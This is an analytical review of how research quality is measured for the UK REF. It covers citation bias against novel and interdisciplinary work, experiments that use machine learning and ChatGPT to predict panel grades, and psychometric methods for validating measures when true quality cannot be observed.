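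Citing-side normalisation avoids categories by dividing each citation by the number of references in the paper that made it. If the policy paper's 12 citations came from papers with 25 references each, it scores 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. A medical paper with 20 citations from papers with 50 references each scores 0.40. This corrects for long reference lists, but not necessarily for fields that publish more papers and so produce more citations. Rafols and colleagues consider it the more robust method, but they couldn't calculate standard errors for it, so Edinburgh's first place may be partly due to chance.

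### Late citations for novel papers

Wang and colleagues followed 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for 14 years. Of these, 11 per cent cited a new combination of journals. They called an article highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1 per cent of its field. They compared these articles with non-novel ones, controlling for field, international co-authorship and the number of authors and references.

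The highly novel articles appeared in journals with impact factors 18 per cent lower, but over 14 years their odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent in their field and year were 40 per cent higher. This raises a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.4 per cent. The citation counts of highly novel articles also varied more, as one would expect of risky research.

In the first three years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles needed at least nine years to do so. Even the oldest outputs in REF 2029 will be only about eight years old when the panels grade them. An article from 2027 will be about two years old, an age at which citations tend to understate how well a highly novel article will later rank.

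Wang and colleagues conclude that standard bibliometric indicators are biased against novelty. The evidence is strong for short citation windows, because early counts understate how novel papers will later score on the same indicator. The journal result is harder to interpret. Editors may have rejected good work because it was unfamiliar, or they may have been right that a typical novel manuscript was riskier, even though a few became very successful.

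Novel articles were also more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. A panel from their own field could therefore underrate them for the same reason that early citations from that field understate their value.

### Reviewers of grant proposals

The larger studies of how experts treat interdisciplinary and novel work concern grant proposals, not published research. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had chosen from 1,238 field codes and given each code a percentage weight. Bromham and colleagues used the balance and distance between these fields to score each proposal from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even mix of very distant fields). Their fitted model is

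chance of funding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score)).

The chance of funding fell from 20.5 per cent at an interdisciplinarity score of 0 to 14.7 per cent at a score of 1. The decline appeared in nearly every research field, so it was not simply the result of researchers in successful fields working with those in less successful ones. It also remained after Bromham and colleagues accounted for the institution and the number of investigators. They could not tell whether reviewers were unfair or the proposals were weaker. The proposals may have been weaker, because collaboration across fields takes time and can produce a less focused plan.

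Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found evidence against the common explanation that the penalty arises because reviewers mark down what they don't understand. They ran a grant competition on endocrine-related disease at an American medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators. Neither side knew the other's identity. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. In the strictest analysis, the difference between the closest and most distant pairings was about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. Because the assignment was random, this is a causal effect, and Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults. If so, an interdisciplinary proposal might score higher with a reviewer who knows little about it and lower when a specialist examines each of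 its parts.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured novelty by counting how many of a proposal's pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and at low levels of novelty a small increase raised the score. Experts closer to a proposal's topic penalised novelty about as much as more distant ones.

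This second result is much less secure than the first. Nobody can assign novelty at random, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel proposals might have lower expected value. They had the control variables they needed for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, which is around 50 proposals at about 14 evaluations each. Since novelty differs only between proposals, the estimate is based on about 50 cases rather than 689.

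Neither grant study applies directly to the REF, because grant reviewers must guess whether an unfamiliar combination will work, while a REF panel can read the results. The panel therefore has less reason to treat novelty as a risk. Grant decisions are also all or nothing. If a funder supports one proposal in six, a single sceptical reviewer may be enough to get one rejected, whereas a published paper that drops from 4* to 3* still earns some funding.

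Journals and conferences review finished work, as the REF does. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), researchers who had tried to publish interdisciplinary work on software engineering reported that reviewers considered their papers out of scope, lacked the necessary expertise or made invalid criticisms. These are the researchers' own accounts, so they don't establish that equally good disciplinary papers fared better. The researchers advised making a paper's relevance to software engineering very clear, and a few suggested becoming established before trying interdisciplinary research at all. If people follow this advice, assessment data will miss part of any penalty for interdisciplinary work, because some of that work will have become more conventional or will never have been done.

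### Sub-areas of computing in REF 2014

In REF 2014, universities labelled each computer science output with a topic, and the panel later published unusually detailed data showing the share of outputs at each star level in each sub-area. In *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process*, Alan Dix, who had sat on the panel, compares these shares with public citation data. He reports that theoretical areas such as logic and algorithms received two to three times as many 4* grades as citations predicted, while applied and human-centred areas received between a third and two-thirds of the predicted number. Artificial intelligence and computer vision received close to the predicted number.

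Dix ran seven versions of the analysis, with different databases, years and treatments of missing citations, and all gave the same overall pattern. Across sub-areas, he found no visible relationship between the share of 4* outputs and the share of highly cited ones, although HEFCE found a correlation of 0.48 for individual computing papers from 2008. A moderate correlation across a whole subject can therefore hide large differences between its sub-areas.

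Newer universities also did worse than their citations predicted. On a measure close to the funding formula, 27 universities fell at least 25 per cent below the prediction, and 22 of them had gained university status in or after 1992. Of the 18 that were at least 25 per cent above it, 17 were older universities.

Dix thinks the panel was probably biased, despite its efforts to be fair. Different citation habits can't easily explain the gap between areas, because one version of the analysis ranked each paper against others worldwide in the same sub-area. Papers in the top 1 per cent of their area could still be up to ten times as likely to get 4* in one area as in another. Many of the areas had hundreds of outputs, so chance is not a good explanation either. Newer universities do more applied work, so a bias against applied work would not average out across their papers and could explain why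 they lost out.

But the citations may be misleading. Ranking papers within a sub-area assumes that the top 1 per cent of every sub-area is equally good. If the best work in logic is better than the best work on the web, a fair panel should give logic more 4* grades. Citations are also a poor measure of rigour, which a theoretical paper can demonstrate with a proof. Dix openly assumes that citations are a valid measure for large groups of computing papers, and his conclusion depends on this. He notes that the panel's preferences match a widespread opinion among computer scientists about which areas are most valuable. The data are consistent with that opinion being either a prejudice or a sound judgement.

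Dix also mentions that panel members may have been more generous to well-known institutions, which could also explain the newer universities' losses. Comparing old and new universities within the same sub-area could help separate the two explanations, but it would require the grades of individual outputs, which the REF destroyed.

### How interdisciplinary work fares in the REF

Rafols and colleagues describe a survey of 5,505 people about Britain's 1996 research assessment exercise, in which 51 per cent of researchers and 48 per cent of panel members thought the exercise inhibited interdisciplinary work. The survey report found no evidence of systematic discrimination against such work. However, the highest scores went to researchers who spent 30 to 40 per cent of their time on it, and those who spent much more did worse.

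An independent review raised the same fear about REF 2014. According to REF 2021, an analysis of the results found that interdisciplinary work had not been at a disadvantage, but universities had submitted less of it than expected. This makes the finding less convincing. If universities submitted only the interdisciplinary outputs they were most confident about, these may have been better than the other submissions, and equal grades would then hide a penalty.

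The organisers responded with new safeguards for 2021. Sub-panels could already refer an output to another sub-panel for advice. Under the REF 2021 protocol, a network of interdisciplinary advisers also worked across the panels, and universities could flag outputs as interdisciplinary. Sub-panels could identify further outputs themselves, and a mistaken flag was not supposed to count against the work. The advisory panel later concluded that these measures had supported equity in the assessment, as REF 2021 reports, but it had recommended them itself. Its chair, Athene Donald, admitted that not everything had worked well. She thought people had not understood the flagging process well, according to Research Professional News' *Athene Donald says REF 2021 processes for flagging interdisciplinary research*.

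Thelwall and colleagues used the flags to test whether replacing panel grades with citations would harm interdisciplinary work. About a tenth of the articles in their analysis had a flag. They found no overall harm. Flagged articles gained from article citations in 20 of the 34 subjects and lost in the rest. They report a probability of 0.081 for this result, but that is the chance of exactly 20 gains. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39 per cent of the time. The gains were clearest in Economics and Law, which had only 25 and 59 flagged articles respectively.

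Thelwall and colleagues call the flags weak data because universities used them inconsistently. Even with perfect flags, their method could not detect a penalty that affected panel scores and citations alike. The study is good evidence that using citations would not add much to whatever penalty the panels impose, but it can't show that the panels impose none.

REF 2029 could provide a better test, because a university may enter the same output in two subjects and have separate panels grade it. If the funding bodies kept both grades, they could check whether a biology panel and a computing panel value the same work differently, although two low grades would still be ambiguous.

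The best-supported finding is that short citation windows put highly novel papers at a disadvantage, a pattern that appears in data on more than a million articles and reverses as citations accumulate. Interdisciplinary grant proposals clearly succeed less often, but whether they deserve to is unknown. The case against journal rankings is plausible but rests mainly on evidence from six departments, and nobody has shown that REF panels undervalue interdisciplinary work as such. Novelty is therefore the quality that cit counts and reviewers are most likely to both undervalue. Early citations understate it, and reviewers may too, if the result from about 50 medical proposals holds more widely. A funder that checked its reviewers' scores against three years of citations could then find that both were low for its most novel projects, and wrongly conclude that the reviewers had been right.

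## Predicting expert ratings with machine learning and language models

Citations come too late to help assess new work, so researchers have tried to predict a panel's grade from information available when an article appears, such as its abstract, its journal and its authors' earlier record. They judge a program by how well it reproduces the experts' grades, so a program that did this perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

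### Learning from the panels' own grades

The first large test used provisional grades from REF 2021. The British funding bodies gave a research team the grades of 148,977 articles, on condition that the team later delete them. *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) describes the main experiment, which used 84,966 articles from 2014 to 2018. The team combined 1* and 2* articles into one class, since neither grade earns funding, and kept 3* and 4* as separate classes.

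The program received up to 1,000 facts about each article. Nine were mostly bibliometric measures, such as the article's citations, the number of authors and the first author's citation record. A tenth was the journal's citation rate, and the rest were the journal's name and the words and phrases in the title, abstract and keywords. The program looked for patterns linking these facts to the grades in half of each subject's articles, then predicted the grades of the other half.

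Thelwall and colleagues tried 32 algorithms. One of the best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree predicts a grade from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the article has more than twice the average number of citations.

In the best case, 72 per cent of the predictions were right, which Thelwall and colleagues describe as 42 per cent above the baseline of guessing. This can't mean 42 percentage points, because the baseline would then be 30 per cent, and always guessing the most common of three classes is right at least a third of the time. The figure makes sense as a share of the possible improvement, as in Cohen's kappa:

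(0.72 − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline) = 0.42.

The baseline is then about 52 per cent.

The program did best in medicine, the physical sciences and economics, but did hardly better than guessing in much of the arts and humanities. According to *Evaluating research quality with large language models*, the correlation between predicted and actual grades ranged from 0.028 in Art and Design to 0.562 in Clinical Medicine.

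The team's report to the funding bodies, *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022), advised against using the predictions to decide grades, even in the eight most predictable subjects. The team simulated an exercise in which panels graded about two-thirds of the articles, including all the newest ones, and the program graded the rest. In these subjects, institutions' predicted and actual average scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.91, and their total scores at 0.945 to 0.998. But a small submission's score could change by up to 25 per cent on the articles the program graded. Across all its articles, the change could reach 8 per cent, which the team considered much too large.

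The program could also estimate how likely each prediction was to be right. When the team kept only the predictions most likely to be right and had panels grade everything else, accuracy rose to 85 per cent, but the program graded only 3,688 articles, about one in 40. The articles that were easy to predict included highly cited ones by large, successful teams in leading journals. Basing funding on such predictions would encourage universities to produce more articles like these.

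Words in the abstracts seemed to help mainly because they revealed particular journals' styles. The REF tells panels to ignore a journal's impact factor, but the program had the journal's name and citation rate, and could also infer its prestige from the text. Adding information from the full texts did not improve accuracy.

Thelwall and colleagues also report the nearest thing to a regrading of REF outputs. They estimate roughly that when two authors submitted the same article to the same sub-panel, it received the same score about 86 per cent of the time. When the article went to different sub-panels, the figure was about 54 per cent. The 86 per cent may overstate how often independent readers would agree, because a sub-panel could have noticed the duplicate or sent both copies to the same readers. The 54 per cent partly reflects differences in the subjects' criteria. A program trained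 on one panel's grades therefore learns that panel's standards, which another panel may not share.

### How a language model scores an article

A language model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can score articles without learning from panel grades. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) tested this kind of scoring in all 34 REF subjects.

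Thelwall and Yaghi turned the REF's guidelines for panel members into instructions for the model, with a separate version for each main panel. The instructions define the star levels and explain originality, significance and rigour. The researchers then sent the model an article's title and abstract and asked for a score. The model returned a short report, and a separate program extracted the star rating from it. They did this 30 times for each article and averaged the ratings.

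Repetition helps because the model gives so many articles 3*. If an article receives 4* five times and 3* the other 25 times, its average is 3.17, which places it above an article that received 3* every time. Later studies mostly use five repetitions, which capture much of the benefit at a lower cost.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, used the probabilities behind the answer instead. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and users can retrieve the five most likely. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for 4*, 0.1 for 3* and 0.1 for 2*, and the remaining tokens are not grades. Dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the score is

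4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4.

On 96,800 articles, this method slightly improved the correlation with REF results. Asking the model directly for the percentage chance of each grade made the correlation substantially worse.

The model's scores are useful only for ranking, because they are higher on average than the panels' scores. Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025), in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT's scores in Clinical Medicine averaged 3.55, compared with 3.27 from the REF. When they told the model to be a "draconian" expert and to use half points, the average fell only to 3.47, and the ranking matched the REF results less well.

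### The department's average as a stand-in

Because the REF destroyed the grades of individual articles, most studies test the scores against the average grade of the department that submitted each article. If half of a department's articles received 4* and half 3*, each counts as 3.5.

This lowers the correlation even if the model is good, because the average contains no information about differences within a department. If the model responds to quality in the same way within and between departments, then

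correlation with the department's average = correlation with the article's grade × correlation between grades and departmental averages.

The last term is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. For Clinical Medicine, Thelwall and colleagues put this at 0.226, and ChatGPT-4o mini reached 0.134. The implied correlation with the articles' own grades is 0.134 ÷ 0.226 = 0.59, which would be about as high as the earlier machine-learning program's.

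But ChatGPT's scores may distinguish strong departments from weak ones without distinguishing a department's better articles from its worse ones. In that case, the correlation with the articles' own grades would be only 0.134 × 0.226 = 0.03. The observed correlation of 0.134 fits both cases, so it doesn't show how well ChatGPT grades individual articles.

Thelwall and Yaghi found signs of the second problem. In several subjects, ChatGPT's correlation was so close to the maximum that it would have had to rank articles almost exactly as the panel did. They considered this implausible and suggested that strong departments may be better at presenting their work in abstracts. ChatGPT's training data may also have included the published REF results, and the model may have linked articles to departments, although its reports never mentioned a department's quality.

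The model could also give strong departments higher scores without recognising them. In Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience, the correlation was 0.78, the highest of any subject. Thelwall and Yaghi had sampled only the highest- and lowest-scoring departments, which raises correlations. The highest-scoring department, at Imperial College London, had submitted mostly neuroscience, while the lowest-scoring ones had submitted more social science. A model that simply gave neuroscience higher scores would therefore have done well on this test.

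A few studies use ratings of individual articles instead of the stand-in. Thelwall and Yaghi cite an earlier test on 51 of Thelwall's own articles, in which ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.67 with private quality scores. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm, 2026) compared three models' scores with a department's internal ratings of 58 articles and found moderate positive correlations. These results make it unlikely that ChatGPT only recognises departments. But both sets of articles are small and come from information science, so the results are weak evidence about physics or history.

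### Results across subjects

*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) is the largest comparison with citations, covering 107,212 articles. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated positively with departmental averages in 33 of 34 subjects, and significantly in 31. They did better than short-term citation rates in 26 subjects and better than long-term rates in 21. The main exception was physics, where citations were more useful.

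Comparing ChatGPT with citations is more informative than looking at the size of either correlation, because the stand-in weakens both. The comparison is not completely fair, since ChatGPT may benefit more from recognising a department's topics or style, and Thelwall tested only one kind of normalised citation rate. But a score that is available on publication day and does about as well as several years of citations could be very useful for recent work.

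ChatGPT-5 mini did even better. When Thelwall compared averages for whole departments, the model's scores correlated more strongly with REF results than citations did in 31 subjects, and the correlation reached 0.905 in one. As with citations, a high correlation for departments is weak evidence of how well the model would grade one paper.

Results also vary between models. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align better than citations with research* (Thelwall, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that combining the scores of ChatGPT-4o and 4o mini worked better than using either alone. *Is Google Gemini better than ChatGPT at evaluating research quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was slightly worse than ChatGPT-4o mini on REF articles. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may predict the panels' grades better.

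There is less evidence on review before publication. Thelwall and Yaghi cite one study in which ChatGPT helped to predict a computer science conference's decisions, and another that compared 11 accepted and 10 rejected submissions to a journal. In the second study, the older ChatGPT-3.5 gave useful rankings but ChatGPT-4o did not. Unpublished manuscripts are a good test because the model's training data is less likely to include a paper's later reception, but 21 submissions are too few to show which model is better.

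Language models predict panel scores much better for the REF's environment statements, in which departments describe their own research environment. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) found correlations with the panels' scores above 0.7 in 14 subjects and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. In the subject that covers media studies and library science, the correlation was 0.81 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.68 for ChatGPT-4o mini.

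Each statement has its own score, so no stand-in is needed. The task also suits a language model because the panel, too, is judging what a department has written about its own work. However, a statement is likely to reveal which university wrote it, so both the panel's and the model's scores may partly reflect reputation. Kousha and colleagues doubt that even these correlations are high enough to hand the assessment over to a model.

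### The odd result in clinical medicine

Thelwall and Yaghi found a negative correlation (−0.12) only in Clinical Medicine, which was surprising because citations and machine learning had both done well there. When Thelwall and colleagues repeated the test with 9,872 articles from all 31 departments, the correlation was positive (0.134).

The first result came from an unlucky sample that included two unusual departments. Leicester had the highest REF average but one of the lowest ChatGPT averages. Warwick had the second-lowest REF average and the second-highest ChatGPT average. Leicester published most often in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, while Warwick published most often in *eLife*, which covers biology and medicine.

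Abstracts in the two leading medical journals report a trial's results but say little about why they matter. Abstracts in *eLife* more often claim that a finding is new or has wide implications. Thelwall and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles that make such claims, or that it undervalues research that directly affects patients. The word "patient" appeared in 47 per cent of the articles with below-median scores but only 28 per cent of the others.

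Patient studies with negative results tended to get the lowest scores. One concluded that combining a cancer drug with radiotherapy was too toxic to study further. Such a finding can spare patients a harmful treatment, but the abstract may not explain this because doctors already understand it.

In a national exercise, this error would not average out, because a department that ran careful trials and plainly reported negative results would lose points on many of its articles at once. A positive correlation across the whole subject could easily hide this.

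### Long words and long sentences

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for features of abstracts that affect ChatGPT's scores but should have nothing to do with quality. They used 99,277 articles from REF 2021. Their main measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

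grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 18, well beyond the end of secondary school.

ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores to more difficult abstracts in 23 of the 34 subjects. Departments' REF averages rose significantly with difficulty in only nine subjects, and fell in six. ChatGPT also scored longer abstracts higher in 22 subjects, but lower in seven, including Clinical Medicine.

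The comparison with the REF exaggerates the difference between ChatGPT and the experts, because using departmental averages in place of the panel's own grades also weakens the correlations for the experts. In Clinical Medicine, the grade level correlated at 0.35 with ChatGPT's scores and at only 0.07 with departmental averages. But if the panel's own grades had also correlated with the grade level at 0.35, the formula above would predict a departmental correlation of 0.35 × 0.226 = 0.08. The use of averages could therefore explain almost all of the gap. In the accepted journal version, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that averaging may account for some of the differences.

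A better comparison was available for six health and life science subjects, using estimated grades for 500 individual articles per subject. The table shows how these grades and ChatGPT's scores correlate with the grade level.

| Subject | ChatGPT's scores | Estimated article grades |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Public Health | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Allied Health Professions | 0.29 | 0.07 |
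| Psychology | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Agriculture | 0.34 | 0.17 |

ChatGPT's correlation is higher in every subject, which supports the concern about style. But the grades are Thelwall's estimates of what the REF would have awarded, so the table compares ChatGPT with one person. His errors would also lower the correlations, though probably not enough to explain the whole gap. If his reliability were 0.3, which is typical of a single reviewer, a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.18, still above the 0.12 in the table.

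These results don't prove that complex language causes higher scores, because technical topics may need longer words and ChatGPT may score those topics higher. An experiment could test this by rewriting the same abstracts in simpler and more complex language, without changing their content, and scoring every version.

### Does predicting the panel measure quality?

Langfeldt and colleagues describe the scores as guesses rather than evaluations, because the models can produce them from the title and abstract alone. They also found the models' written reports less insightful than the experts'. An experienced researcher can learn a lot from an abstract, which usually gives the question, the method and the main result. But an abstract can't reveal a mistake in the analysis that the authors missed, so two articles with the same abstract would get about the same score even if one contained a fatal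 error.

A high correlation may also be a sign that the panel reviewed articles superficially. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that REF assessors may often rely on titles and abstracts when they lack the expertise to evaluate an article properly. If so, a model could predict their grades well because neither the model nor the assessors had examined the methods.

The model's scores may also reflect reputation, even when the prompt leaves out the authors and journal, because scholarly text contains many clues to prestige, such as fashionable topics and the house styles of leading journals. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) found that ChatGPT's scores correlated positively with citation counts in every field it tested, and Kousha and Thelwall report that articles in higher-impact journals tend to score higher. We would expect both results whether the model recognised good research or the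 kind of research that prestigious journals publish.

Authors could also game the model, as they could citation counts. The REF 2021 articles appeared between 2014 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so nobody wrote their abstracts to raise its scores. If funding depended on those scores, authors could exaggerate their claims or use more complicated language without improving the research. Thelwall and Yaghi warn that this could make abstracts less useful to readers.

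### A cheap second opinion

The best argument for these tools is that they can help find a panel's errors without replacing the panel. Thelwall and colleagues spent about $500 on their experiments with 9,872 articles, or about 5 cents each. At that rate, scoring all 148,977 articles for which the funding bodies supplied grades would cost about $7,500, a tiny fraction of the cost of REF 2021.

Suppose a panel grades 1,000 articles and gets 100 of them wrong. A model's predictions differ greatly from the panel's grades for 50 of these and for 135 of the 900 that the panel graded correctly. An extra reader who re-examined those 185 articles could correct up to half of the panel's errors. A random sample of 185 would contain about 18 misgraded articles. The model would therefore be useful even though the panel had graded most of the flagged articles correctly.

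This only works if the model and the panel make different mistakes. If both undervalue articles in a plain style or on an unfashionable topic, the model will not flag them. The extra reader should also not see the model's score. Otherwise the model's known weaknesses could affect the panel's scores. For example, a reader might lower a correct 4* for a medical trial with negative results because the model scored it lower.

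Thelwall and colleagues proposed similar uses for their machine-learning program, such as checking final scores for consistency or breaking ties. They also suggested giving panels predictions from programs trained on other panels' grades. A computing panel assessing a paper on biological modelling could then see how the biology panel would probably have graded it. The panel would save no time, but it might notice that it had graded the paper lower because of its own standards.

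Copyright would limit an official exercise's use of full texts. According to Thelwall and colleagues, British law lets researchers process full texts for academic research, but using them in practical evaluation without permission would breach copyright. A model given only abstracts may be able to flag a surprising grade, but someone still has to read the article to find out whether the grade is wrong.

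## What agreement can show when true value is unobservable

When a specialist rereads an article because a language model flagged its grade, the reread adds another opinion about the article's quality. Researchers have compared citations, panels, second reviewers and computer programs with one another, but never with the quality of the work itself. Traag and Waltman treated the REF panels' grades as the gold standard because the REF relies on peer review and academics seem to accept it. They conceded that metrics might reflect quality better than the panels do, and that nobody can tell without an independent third measure.

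A little algebra shows why. Suppose that panel grades and citations both have a variance of 1, that grades correlate with true value at a, and that citations correlate with it at b. Whatever true value doesn't explain in each score is error. The correlation between the two measures is then

r = a × b + s,

where s is the covariance of their errors. Researchers observe only r, so they have one equation with three unknowns. Even if the errors are unrelated (s = 0), a correlation of 0.35 could mean that a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, or the reverse. If the errors may be related, the correlation doesn't even show that either measure is any good.

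### One correlation, two explanations

Imagine that both measures respond to an article's true value and to its authors' reputation, and that the two are unrelated. Each measure correlates with true value at 0.5 and with reputation at 0.7. Statisticians call these figures loadings. The measures then correlate with each other at

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.74.

Two measures that load 0.86 on true value and ignore reputation also correlate at 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74.

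| | Both follow reputation | Both follow only true value |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on true value | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Loading on reputation | 0.70 | 0 |
| Correlation between the measures | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of their average with true value | 0.54 | 0.92 |

A larger sample would only make the 0.74 estimate more precise. Averaging the measures hardly helps if both reflect reputation, because the average will reflect it too.

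Psychologists and medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Their remedies all add information, such as more measures or more groups of cases, and require an assumption about the errors.

### Testing a measure against a theory

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with attributes such as anxiety, for which no existing test or expert rating counts as the right answer. Cronbach and Meehl called such a postulated attribute a construct. To find out whether a test measures a construct, they proposed predicting what else should be true if it did, and checking as many of these predictions as possible.

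In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly under painful electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to the students' career aims. When the first two predictions hold and the third fails, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

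Researchers could test panel grades the same way. If the grades measure quality, highly graded findings should replicate more often. Removing a famous author's name from a paper should lower its grade if panels are grading reputation.

This method needs a theory that links quality to the predictions, and the theory may be wrong. If highly graded papers replicated no more often than others, the grades might be poor, the replications might be bad, or replicability might matter less to quality than the theory assumed. Successful predictions can also mean little when they result from a shared error. Grades might predict citations, prizes and invitations to speak only because all of these follow reputation. Cronbach and Meehl therefore give more weight to successful predictions about very different things.

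They also show how to put rough limits on a measure's validity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the reliable variance in its scores is unrelated to creativity. In the reputation example, a correlation of 0.7 with reputation would make at least 49 per cent of the variance irrelevant. The loading on true value could then be at most √0.51 = 0.71, which rules out 0.86. But this limit holds only if reputation is unrelated to quality. If good researchers earn good reputations, part of the 49 per cent reflects quality.

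A measure can also become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first had reason to take seriously because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. They came to trust it over touch because it gave consistent melting points and a nearly linear relation with gas pressure, and because physicists eventually had a theory that explained these results. A metric that began by imitating a panel could come to be trusted over the panel in the same way, but it would need regularities of this kind, and a high correlation with the panel isn't one of them.

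Few psychologists have done this work thoroughly. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that researchers often use the term construct validity but rarely quantify it, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### Separating the trait from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum: reliability is agreement between very similar methods, and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two panel members who read the same article and see the same journal name is close to the reliability end. A panel's judgment and a citation count seem to be more different methods, but they are less different if the journal influences both.

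Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations to find out how much of a score comes from the method. As an early example of why this is necessary, they cite the psychologist E. L. Thorndike's 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected a general impression of each child.

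The matrix below is an invented example that applies the idea to research. A panel and a language model each give the same articles separate ratings for rigour and originality.

| | Panel: rigour | Panel: originality | Model: rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: originality | 0.52 | | |
| Model: rigour | 0.61 | 0.36 | |
| Model: originality | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

In a model where a panel and a program each rate rigour and originality, every rating loads 0.5 on its own trait, 0.6 on a reputation that affects all four ratings, and 0.4 on a general impression peculiar to the panel or the program. The panel's and the program's ratings of rigour correlate at 0.61. But the panel's ratings of rigour also correlate at 0.36 with the program's ratings of originality, a different trait measured by a different method. This 0.36 comes from reputation, which can't be seen from the 0.61 alone, and only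 the remaining 0.25 is specific to rigour.

The 0.36 could also arise, though, because rigorous work tends to be original. Campbell and Fiske thought that in practice researchers could perhaps hope only for "relative validity", meaning agreement on a trait beyond whatever the methods share. Overall quality is a bigger problem. It would raise all four ratings, as reputation does, so the matrix can't separate the two. The matrix also can't detect an error confined to one trait. If long equations made an article look rigorous to both the panel and the model, this error would raise the 0.61 and look like validity.

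The REF gives each output a single grade, which can't fill such a matrix. Italy's reviewers scored originality, rigour and impact separately, so their scores fill half of one.

### Adding a third measure

With three measures whose errors are unrelated, all three loadings follow from the correlations. Each correlation is then the product of two loadings, so r₁₂ = l₁ × l₂, r₁₃ = l₁ × l₃ and r₂₃ = l₂ × l₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves l₁², and

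l₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃).

If panel grades correlate with citations at 0.42 and with replication results at 0.35, and citations correlate with replication results at 0.30, the panel's loading is √(0.42 × 0.35 ÷ 0.30) = 0.7. The loading is 0.42 ÷ 0.7 = 0.6 for citations and 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.5 for replication results.

This can easily give the wrong answer, even though it seems to supply the missing gold standard. In the earlier case, panel grades and citations both load 0.5 on true value and 0.7 on reputation. If we add replication results that load 0.5 on true value and zero on reputation, the correlations are 0.74 between grades and citations and 0.25 for each of the other pairs.

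| | Actual loading on true value | Loading from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Panel grades | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Citations | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Replication results | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The formula gives the two contaminated measures exactly the loadings they would have had without the reputation effect. It makes the uncontaminated measure look worst, because that measure disagrees with the other two. The model's fit does not reveal the problem, since three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. An estimated loading above 1 would indicate a problem, but a shared error need not produce such an estimate.

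A fourth measure provides a partial check. If all errors are unrelated, r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, because both are the product of the same four loadings. If the fourth measure behaved like the replication results, the two products would be 0.74 × 0.25 = 0.185 and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so some of the errors would have to be related. But the mismatch would be the same if the errors in grades and citations were unrelated while the replication results and the fourth measure shared an error. There would be no mismatch if all four measures followed reputation equally.

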